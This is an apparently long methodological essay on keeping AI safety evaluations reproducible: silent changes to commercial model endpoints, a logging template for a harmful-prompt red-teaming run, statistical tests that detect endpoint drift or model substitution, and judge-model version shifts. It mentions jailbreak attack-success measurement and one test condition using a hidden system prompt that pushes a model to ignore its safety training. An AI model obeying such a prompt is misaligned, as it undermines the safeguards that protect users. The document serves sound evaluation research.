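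The delay in disclosure also made the problem hard to notice. Anthropic opened the incident in early September and gave the dates on the 9th, more than a month after the first fault began. Anyone who had recorded when they ran their prompts could then check whether the faults had affected their results and rerun the prompts if necessary, but someone who had written only "August 2025" could not rule out an effect.

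### Cases from 2026

Anthropic had further trouble in spring 2026, this time in its products rather than its API. Two of the three changes involved were the lowered default effort and the added line in the system prompt, both in Claude Code. In the third, on 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them quicker to resume. The software was supposed to do this once per session, but a bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

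The three changes also affected the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude. A group that used it to test Opus 4.6 that spring could have reported the correct model name and still measured three or four different systems. Calling the API directly and setting the effort level explicitly would have avoided all three changes.

OpenAI's API has had problems too. In May, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was "performing worse for some users" and applied a fix about eight hours later, according to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's status notices. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records that in August, GPT-5.6 Terra returned some incomplete or malformed answers for around ten and a half hours. Such a fault could make a baseline look less helpful but also safer, because half an answer to a dangerous question may contain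 nothing harmful. On 27 October, OpenAI opened another investigation, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered all the main ways of sending text to the model through the API, including the batch service, which suits large evaluations.

A Google model name can start pointing to a different model, or it can stop working. The vendor EvoLink warned its customers that the alias gemini-pro-latest would switch from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6 March 2026, and that the named version, gemini-3-pro-preview, would shut down on 9 March. Programs that used the alias would change models without an error message, while those that used the named version would fail visibly three days later.

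Sometimes nobody outside the company can tell whether anything changed. In August 2026 a user asked on Google's developer forum, *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026). The user's program had been scoring short audio clips at temperature zero, with the same settings, since 15 April, and the scores had recently become less consistent. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* page listed the model's latest update as February 2026. This is some evidence against a new model, but the software or chips that served it could still have changed. The user could rule out their own settings as the cause because they had kept them the same. Statistical tests can help determine whether the model's behaviour changed if a group has saved earlier answers to compare with.

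| Case | What changed | Would a dated snapshot have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Fine-tuning, perhaps also filters | Yes, until its retirement |
| GPT-4o on band gaps, November 2024 | Probably the weights | Probably |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Weights and system prompt | Yes, through the API |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Routing, chip configuration and compiler | No |
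| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Default effort, handling of earlier reasoning, system prompt | No, unless called directly through the API |
| gemini-pro-latest, March 2026 | The model behind the alias | Only for three days |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and 6.1 Sol, 2026 | Unknown | Probably not |

### A record for one run

An exact model name protects a study against some of these changes. For the others, researchers need a record that lets them work out later what they measured. The record below is for an invented run in which the university group sent 400 harmful prompts to its baseline, Claude Opus 4.7, on 3 December 2026.

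| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name requested | claude-opus-4-7 |
| Kind of name | Fixed snapshot, according to Anthropic's documentation on the day |
| Name returned with the answers | claude-opus-4-7, in all 400 |
| Provider and route | Anthropic's own API, version of 21 October 2026 |
| Start and end | 3 December 2026, 09:12 to 10:47 UTC |
| System prompt | None |
| Prompts | File harmful-400-v2, one prompt per conversation, one answer each |
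| Sampling settings | None; this API version does not accept a temperature |
| Reasoning setting | Effort "high", set explicitly |
| Longest answer allowed | 8,000 tokens; two answers reached the limit |
| Tools and web search | Off |
| Provider's filters | Default; seven requests blocked, counted as refusals |
| Errors | Three timeouts, each repeated once |
| Version fingerprint | None returned; request numbers saved |
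| Raw outputs | All requests and complete responses, with times, in the project archive |
| Provider's status page | No faults listed for these hours on 5 December; check again before submission |

Several entries record that something was absent. Without them, a reader could not tell whether the group had sent no system prompt or had forgotten to mention one. The same goes for temperature. Mahmoudi and colleagues found that 73 of the 200 open-source programs they studied contained at least one request that left temperature unset, so the provider's default applied.

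An API may return a different model name from the one requested. OpenAI's API, for example, has usually responded to an alias with the name of the dated snapshot behind it, so a group that used an alias by mistake may still be able to recover the version from its saved responses. Some of OpenAI's models have also returned a "system fingerprint", a short code for the configuration that produced the answer. If the code changes halfway through a run, the group has good reason to repeat the first half. An unchanged code does not guarantee that every layer stayed the same.

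The route used to access a model matters because the same model can run on different systems. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's account of its faults, lists three ways to access Claude: Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A fault may affect these routes to different degrees.

The raw outputs are the most valuable part of the record, since nobody can recreate them once the model is withdrawn. Chen and colleagues published all of theirs, so Narayanan and Kapoor could read the March version's reasoning and see that it had skipped the divisions. Saved answers also let researchers correct a scoring rule without running the model again. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but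 began the word with a capital letter. Someone with only the two percentages would have concluded that the model had stopped following the instruction. For harmful prompts, researchers may have to keep the answers in a restricted archive, because some could be dangerous to publish.

Most of this can be automated. The program that sends the prompts already has the settings and can save them to a file with each response. The model name should be set in one place in the code. Mahmoudi and colleagues' checker raised 2,472 warnings about unpinned versions in 72 programs, or about 34 per program. Anyone correcting those by hand could easily miss one.

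The full table can go in an appendix, but the main text should identify the baseline, which some published papers don't do. One sentence is enough: "We compared our model with claude-opus-4-7 through Anthropic's API on 3 December 2026, with high reasoning effort, no system prompt and the provider's default filters."

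## Checking that the endpoint did not change during the study

The university group's run against Claude Opus 4.7 took 95 minutes on one morning in December. Suppose a reviewer then asks for 200 harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, and the group sends them to the same snapshot with the same settings in March. The group will report both results in one row, with 11% attack success from December and, say, 4% over-refusal from March. That row describes one system only if the endpoint stayed the same in between. For example, no version of GPT-4 had both its opinion-poll score from March 2023 and its jailbreak score from June 2023.

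### Identical requests, different answers

An unchanged endpoint can give different answers to the same request, so resending an old prompt and comparing the two answers doesn't show whether the endpoint changed. The OpenAI forum post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the arithmetic. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that nearly all endpoints vary mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, changes. With software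 that removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities, but once the model picks a different token, the rest of the answer can change too.

Serving software can also change a model's output, even when the weights and sampling settings stay fixed. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) isolated this effect by running five open-weight models through five popular serving programs and a reference program.

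A useful check therefore has to determine whether the answers from December and March differ by more than ordinary variation would explain.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that P, the distribution of answers the endpoint gave in December, is the same as Q, the distribution in March. The group collects a sample from each, measures how far apart the samples are, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. The test's power is the probability that it detects a given kind of change.

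Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language models, using a measure of distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two answers are. The kernel that worked best in their experiments counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

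The distance then compares similarity within each set with similarity between the sets, always for answers to the same prompt:

MMD = (average k within December) + (average k within March) − 2 × (average k between December and March)

In an example with one prompt, two answers from each month, and each word treated as a token, the model answered "I cannot help you" and "I cannot help here" in December, and "I will not help" and "I will not answer" in March. The two answers from each month match in three positions, but any December answer matches any March answer only in the first word. The distance is therefore 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. If the endpoint had not changed, answers from different months would have been about as similar as answers from the same month, and the distance would have been close to zero.

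To get a p-value, the group randomly shuffles all the answers into two new sets of the original sizes, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If P = Q, the labels "December" and "March" are arbitrary, so the real distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. In the tiny example, there are six ways to divide four answers into a first and a second pair. Two of them, the real division and its mirror image, give a distance of 4, so p = 2/6, or 0.33. With so few answers, even a complete change of wording can't produce a low p-value.

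Gao and colleagues used sets of 250 answers, ten to each of 25 prompts, with up to 50 tokens per answer. They tried the test on altered copies of open-weight models. Some copies were quantized, meaning that their weights were stored with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run. Others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The median power against these changes was 77.4%, so the test would typically miss almost one in four changes. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

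The kernel test needs only the text of the answers, so it works on closed models. The researchers' most expensive audit of a commercial service cost $0.93. But to use the test, the group needed to collect and keep several answers to each of a small set of prompts at the start of the study. Its December archive contains only one answer to each of 400 prompts, so there are no pairs of December answers to the same prompt to compare.

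### Ranking answers against a local copy

If the weights are available, the tester can generate as many reference answers as needed. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use this to get by with one API request per prompt. The test has four steps:

1. Send each of 100 prompts to the API once, and to a trusted local copy of the model 100 times.
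2. Score every answer by how unexpected its tokens are to the local copy. For each token, take its place in the local copy's ordering of possible next tokens, with 1 for the most likely, then average the logarithms of these places.
3. For each prompt, find where the API's score falls among the m local scores: r = (number of lower local scores + U × number of equal ones) / m, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
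4. Check whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the API serves the same model.

If 63 of 100 local scores are lower than the API's, two are equal and U happens to be 0.5, then r = (63 + 1) / 100 = 0.64. One such value means little, but if most of the 100 values are close to 1, the API's answers are consistently less expected than the local ones. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness. With the n values in order from smallest to largest, r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎, it is

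ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The term (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the *i*-th value would fall if all *n* values were evenly spaced. The four values 0.64, 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97 give a statistic of 0.56, compared with about 0.02 for four evenly spaced values.

Zhu and colleagues had an altered model answer between 0 and 100% of requests and averaged the test's power over that range. The test's average power was 0.86 to 0.90 when the alteration was a hidden system prompt that encouraged the model to ignore its safety training. It was 0.39 to 0.64 for models quantized to 4 bits and 0.05 to 0.13 for models quantized to 8 bits.

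The rank-based test also avoids one weakness of the kernel test. A service for the open-weight model Mistral left out the space at the start of its answers, so the characters no longer lined up with the reference answers and the kernel test raised an alarm in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the kernel test raised an alarm in only 21% of trials.

Researchers outside Anthropic and OpenAI can't use the rank-based test on Claude or GPT-6, because the test requires a local copy of the model and they don't have the weights. It is useful when the baseline is an open-weight model that a commercial host runs.

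### Tracking the probabilities of one token

The output text shows only which tokens the model picked. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. A log-probability of −0.10 means a probability of about 90%, and −2.60 means about 7%. These numbers can shift long before the text changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a single-letter prompt, "x", and requests one token of output with its log-probabilities.

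The log-probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, so the test compares averages. For each of n tokens, take the mean log-probability over the requests before (āᵢ) and after (b̄ᵢ). The statistic is the average size of the shift:

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

If a token is missing from one response, the test gives it the lowest log-probability in that response, because its true value can't be higher.

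Suppose two tokens had mean log-probabilities of −0.10 and −2.60 before, and −0.14 and −2.30 after. Then S = (0.04 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.17. As in the kernel test, the researchers shuffle the responses between the two sets to see how large S gets by chance. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.17 or more, p = 4/1,000 = 0.004, and ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They measured the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878, and the kernel test 0.670. Testing once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions, and $146 with the kernel test. Log-probability tracking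 could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but all three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

The main limitation is access. Of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. These included all of xAI's available models and several of OpenAI's. Providers can also restrict access during a study. One afternoon in September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, although its own API still accepted one.

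### Thirty-seven suspected changes, none at OpenAI

Because the method is cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's.

They used a much stricter rule here than in the laboratory. An alarm required S to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The worked example, with S = 0.17, would not have raised an alarm despite its p-value. A looser rule would have been hard to use because an hourly test with a threshold of p ≤ 0.004 would produce about 35 false alarms per endpoint per year. But an S of 1.0 is a large shift. It means the typical token's probability changes by a factor of about 2.7.

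| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 13 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models, most of them on services that host other companies' models. The changes in closed models included one in Grok 4 at xAI and one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. Neither name includes a date, so each may be an alias that the provider switched to a new version.

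OpenAI's result is reassuring, but 6.9 years is a short time to look for rare events. If changes happen independently at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in 6.9 years is exp(−6.9λ). Setting this to 5% gives λ = ln(20) / 6.9 ≈ 0.43, so the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a three-month study would have about a 10% chance of encountering one. The upper limit could be higher if the 19 endpoints share servers or update schedules, because they would provide less independent evidence.

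Even so, these results are evidence against the common assumption that a provider will eventually change a pinned closed snapshot without announcing it. The open-weight models had roughly one suspected change per endpoint per year. If OpenAI's endpoints had changed that often, the chance of seeing none would have been about one in a thousand. A researcher who replaces a dated OpenAI snapshot with an open-weight model on a commercial host may well end up with a less stable baseline.

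The evidence doesn't extend to every closed model. None of the ten providers was Anthropic or Google, so the monitoring missed the faults that affected Claude during the same period, in August and September 2025. It could also have missed smaller changes at OpenAI, or a gradual change that never moved S much from one day to the next. A group that uses a dated OpenAI snapshot can reasonably expect it to stay the same, and can check this for a few cents. There is much less evidence that other closed models stay the same.

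### Closed endpoints that return only text

A later method gets some of the same sensitivity from text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost exactly the same probability. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change in the model. A border input sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in the model is enough to make it produce only one of them.

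To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produced more than one first token. The researchers found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. To monitor an endpoint, they recorded 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then sent each input three more times at every check. They needed several inputs because three answers to a single input would all match a quarter of the time by chance. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

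In a field test, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change within 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one, so programs that specified the old model by its full name received answers from the new one.

The newest closed models are difficult to monitor this way. The method works best at temperature zero, which some of them no longer let users set. It also needs the first token the model generates, which users can't see when a service hides the reasoning before the answer. For such models, the kernel test is the most practical of these options. It needs more text, but Gao and colleagues ran it at temperature 1, where answers vary a lot.

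### When only some requests go elsewhere

All of these tests work best when a change affects every request. Even at its worst, Anthropic's 2025 routing error left most requests to Sonnet 4 unaffected. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic says that bugs alone were responsible and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Deliberate substitution would look similar from outside. For example, a provider could send a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model and charge full price for all of it.

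A second model that supplies only a small share of the answers is hard to detect. In the kernel test, if its share is ρ, the average features of the answers move a fraction ρ of the way towards that model's. MMD is a squared distance, so it grows in proportion to ρ², and replacing 10% of the answers produces only 1% of the MMD that replacing all of them would. In log-probability tracking, S grows roughly in proportion to ρ, so the same replacement would produce about a tenth of the full shift and could easily stay below 1.0.

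*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) instead looks for individual answers that don't fit, in three steps.

First, it scores each answer under the claimed model. For every token it takes the surprisal, −log of the token's probability, and subtracts the average surprisal that the model itself would expect at that point. It adds up these differences over the answer and divides by their expected standard deviation:

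z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance)

An answer from the claimed model should have a z near 0. An answer from another model may contain several tokens to which the claimed model assigns low probability, which raises z.

Second, it adjusts for settings. Honest hosts use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, and these shift the scores of all answers together. The method finds the temperature at which the batch's z values sum as close to zero as possible, and scores every answer at that temperature.

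Third, it counts the answers with z above 3. The tester generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and sets the alarm threshold high enough that each configuration would exceed it at most about 5% of the time.

The researchers tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. On 26 ordinary endpoints with no sign of substitution, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model answered about 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, the test almost never detected that release, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

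In the same experiments, adapted versions of the kernel and rank-based tests had zero power against 10% substitution. This somewhat understates how well they would work for checking a single endpoint over time, because allowing for every legitimate configuration raised their thresholds. The university group would not need that allowance, since it would want to detect configuration changes too.

API-TAIL needs the weights of the claimed model, so it can't check a closed baseline either. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that needs only text and an endpoint that the tester trusts to serve the right model. IRIS asks for random digits or strings, because models' answers to such requests have characteristic biases. A program learns which answers are unusual for the trusted endpoint. If 5% of its answers are unusual, 85% of a suspected substitute's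 are, and 21% of the answers under test are, the estimated share from the substitute is (0.21 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 20%. When 30% of answers came from a substitute, IRIS detected it with an average power of 0.85 among pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough. A group with a closed baseline could in principle use answers it collected in December as the trusted reference, but the researchers designed IRIS for comparing providers.

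| Test | What the tester needs | Reported cost | Usable for a closed baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | Several answers per prompt from both dates | Under $1 per audit | Yes |
| Rank-based test | The model's weights and one answer per prompt | 100 API requests and 10,000 local answers | No |
| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log-probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | Sometimes |
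| Border inputs | Temperature near zero and a visible first token | $2.20 a year, hourly | Sometimes |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights and one answer per prompt | Under $0.16 and a few minutes of computing | No |
| IRIS | A trusted endpoint and answers from likely substitutes | Depends on a pilot test | In principle |

### What an alarm doesn't reveal

A positive test shows that the distribution of answers changed, but not why. New weights, a different system prompt and new chips can all cause a positive result. Asking the provider may not help. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted four companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

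Providers could offer proof instead. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a provider publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, which works like a fingerprint of the weights without revealing them. An auditor would then send ordinary-looking requests and ask the provider to prove that the committed model had produced the answers, within normal rounding error. Proving a small random sample is enough, and the prototype slowed the service by only about 1%. In one example, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of its traffic, even if each altered answer has only a 1% chance of being detected. The scheme depends on the provider's cooperation.

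An alarm is also weak evidence of how much an alignment score has changed. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on a programming test (R² = 0.392). No comparable figure exists for attack success rates or over-refusal. A large shift in the first token after "x" might leave refusals unchanged.

For claims about harmlessness, a change that log-probability tracking misses is more worrying. If a provider adds a stricter filter for questions about weapons, tracking that sends only the letter "x" will not detect it, because those requests will pass through as before. The choice of prompts also affected the results of Gao and colleagues' audits, where one host's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed the test on Wikipedia text but failed on programming and general instructions. The university group should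 therefore draw its 25 test prompts from the study itself, including some harmful ones, and collect ten answers to each at the start and again at the end. A study that uses a commercial judge model needs a separate check for the judge.

### After an alarm

If a test suggests that the endpoint changed, the group should first repeat it with new answers. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed, and the result may also have come from a temporary fault that is already over. The group should also compare its own records for the two dates, because a changed default in its software would look the same as a change at the provider.

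If the alarm persists, the provider's changelog and status page may explain it, as Together AI's did. They are worth checking more than once. During its 2025 incident, Anthropic did not add Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models until 12 September, so a user of that model who checked on the 11th would have found no warning.

Then the group should measure the effect on its own results. Suppose it sends 200 of December's harmful prompts to the endpoint again in March, and the number that produce a harmful answer has risen from 22 (11%) to 36 (18%). Of the individual answers, 19 changed from safe to harmful and 5 from harmful to safe. If the endpoint had not changed, each of these 24 switches would have been equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would have been about 0.7%. Ordinary variation is therefore a poor explanation for the rise in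 the attack success rate.

The 4% over-refusal rate was measured in March, so it should be reported with the higher attack success rate from that month. Pairing it with December's 11% would make the baseline look both safer and more helpful than it was on either date. The best solution is to resend all 400 harmful prompts and report both rates from March, with December's result as an earlier measurement. If the group had found almost no difference on the 200 prompts, it could have kept the December figure, but should still have reported the alarm and the repeat's result.

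If the group can't do a full repeat because the provider has withdrawn the snapshot or the budget has run out, it can report the December and March results separately, with their dates, and drop the claim that they describe a single model. If it tracked the endpoint every day, it may also be able to identify and keep the answers from before the change.

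## Keeping the judge fixed when it is also a commercial model

A baseline's score can change even if its answers stay the same, because the judge may have changed. Suppose the university group saves its baseline's answers to 200 harmless requests in December, and a judge model rates them from 1 to 10. If the group sends the same file to a newer version of the judge in June, the average rating may be half a point higher. Someone who sees only the two averages would conclude that the baseline had become more helpful.

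Judges also score transcripts for misaligned behaviour, as in Petri, a set of alignment tests that Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri has been part of Anthropic's assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. If the judge changed between two assessments, some of the difference between the two models' scores could come from the judge.

Vendors retire closed judges just as they retire closed baselines. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the original judges of several win-rate benchmarks. Two of these, AlpacaEval and the first version of Arena-Hard, used gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI withdrew in 2026. The second version of Arena-Hard defaults to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027. Anyone who judges with GPT-4.1 will have to switch, and needs to know how the switch affects the scores.

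### Three judge updates on the same proposals

People who replace a judge often expect the newer version to be stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested this with old and new versions of three open-weight models. Both versions of each model scored the same 348 research proposals, derived from machine-learning conference submissions, with the same prompt and sampling settings. Because each version's weights were also fixed, any systematic difference in scores had to come from the update.

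They set aside 48 proposals as an anchor set: 12 with no known flaws, 12 with clear flaws and 24 ordinary submissions. The table gives the average shift in scores as a number of standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread. The last column shows how much of the top 30% changed when the new version did the ranking.

| Update | Shift on the anchors | Shift on other proposals | Change in the top 30% |
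|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Qwen's scores shifted by roughly half a point. Gemma's shift on the other proposals was small enough to be chance. The average hardly matters for Mistral, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal but no longer turned those judgments into different scores. When the researchers asked it only to list flaws, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones.

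Some of the turnover in the top 30% would have happened without an update, since a judge doesn't give the same scores twice. When the old Mistral version scored the proposals again, 38% of the proposals in its top 30% dropped out. Zhang and Yang estimate that the updates added about 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Three updates are too few to estimate how often judges become more lenient, but enough to refute the rule that newer judges are stricter. Two commercial pairs also differed in opposite directions on the anchors. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 more lenient than its "flash" model.

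Zhang and Yang tested whether the newer versions scored proposals differently because they knew more about the topics. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same background facts about each proposal, which changed the gap between versions by only about 0.06 standard deviations. Irrelevant facts changed it at least as much. Adding context to the prompt is therefore unlikely to bring the old scores back.

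### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a simple model:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment of an answer on one criterion, and each w is the weight that criterion gets. The offset b raises or lowers every total, and the function g turns the total into a score. An update to the judge can change the weights, b or g, and each change needs a different remedy.

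If only b changes, the origin of the scale has moved. The new judge scores every answer higher or lower by the same amount, but ranks them in the same order. Researchers can estimate the shift from the anchors and correct the old scores.

An updated judge can rank the same answers differently if it weights its criteria differently. For example, if the old version gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and care in avoiding harm 0.3, while the new one uses 0.4 and 0.6, a more helpful but less careful answer could rank first under the old version and second under the new one.

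| Answer | Helpfulness | Care | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| C | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

A beat B under the old judge but loses to B under the new one. No formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because A and C had the same old score and now have different ones. The remedy is to rescore all the answers with the new judge or to keep using the old one.

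If g becomes nearly flat, the judge gives good and bad answers almost the same score, as the new Mistral version did. Rescoring with such a judge is useless, and so is correcting the old scores to match it. Researchers should reject the judge or find a prompt that works. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread in Mistral's scores, but the spread remained at least 42% narrower than the old version's.

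Zhang and Yang propose checking for these failures in a fixed order, with about 200 judge calls on the anchors:

| Check | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half the scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use the new judge |
| Order | The old and new rankings agree less well than two runs of either version | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
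| Origin | The order is intact, but more than 10% of anchors cross the pass mark | Correct the old scores with the anchors |

The researchers settled these thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the exact numbers are a starting point. The two commercial pairs were a fresh test of the rule, and both needed a correction under it. For the GPT pair, the researchers then scored 220 more proposals. The shift was 0.73 standard deviations, well above the 0.45 measured on the anchors, and 33% of proposals crossed the pass mark, compared with 12.5% of anchors. The correction reduced the 33% to 19%. The anchor scores had correctly shown that the judge was stricter, but the difference was larger than they indicated.

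Real updates don't always fit one category. Qwen's update was mainly a change of origin, yet a straight-line correction removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Such a correction can fix an average, which is what most alignment studies report, but it can't recover the score the new judge would have given a particular answer.

Gemma's average score changed little between versions, but its ranking of the proposals changed a lot. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. It also agreed with human reviewers better than any of the other five open-weight judges. An improved judge can therefore still make the old scores unusable for comparison.

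A judge's failures also depend on the material it grades. When Zhang and Yang used the same Mistral versions to review computer code, the newer version was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient but still distinguished correct code from faulty code. Anchors for an alignment study should come from that study's own prompts and answers, because an audit on research proposals would reveal little about how a judge treats refusals.

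### Upgrades that do not improve the judge

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether upgrading a judge reliably makes it more accurate. They used four collections of human or expert judgments to test larger models (Qwen3, from 1.7 billion up to 32 billion parameters) and newer releases (MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7).

Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a clear gain after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the two smallest Qwen models. On LLMBar, a set of pairs that can mislead the judge into picking the worse answer, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons showed a significant improvement, and no judge was best on all four collections.

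Similar accuracy doesn't show that researchers can swap neighbouring MiniMax releases freely. Two judges can each be right on 80% of pairs and still disagree on 40% of them, if they make their mistakes on different pairs. They can also produce different win rates, because one judge's mistakes may favour the baseline while the other's favour the new model.

More accurate judges were less biased, but bias remained. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen model's verdicts and 14.7% of MiniMax M2.7's. Asking one model several times helped little, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

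The software around the judge also needs to stay the same. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two judges debated each pair of answers. If the program couldn't read a verdict in the first round, it recorded a vote for answer A. Because the researchers had not saved the judges' raw responses, they could not tell how much of the large change in accuracy came from the debate rather than this default. A group should count the unreadable verdicts and report how it handled them.

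### Detecting a changed judge with human-labelled anchors

When a score falls during a long study, researchers may not know whether the baseline or the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, addresses this with anchors, which are saved answers that people have labelled. A change in the baseline can't affect these answers, so if the judge starts to score them differently, the judge has changed.

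The method has five steps:

1. Before the study, people score a set of answers, for example 200, on scales from 0 to 1. These answers and their human scores stay fixed.
2. The judge scores all the anchors once. For each anchor, the researchers calculate g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2, which always lies between 0 and 1. The average, q, is the judge's normal gap from the human scores.
3. During the study, after every fifth ordinary answer, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.
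4. The researchers place an imaginary bet that the judge has become more lenient. They start with 1 unit and multiply it by 1 + λ(g − q) after each anchor. The stake λ may depend only on earlier results. A second bet, with the sign reversed, pays off if the judge has become stricter.
5. They raise an alarm when any bet reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of qualities the judge scores and α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm.

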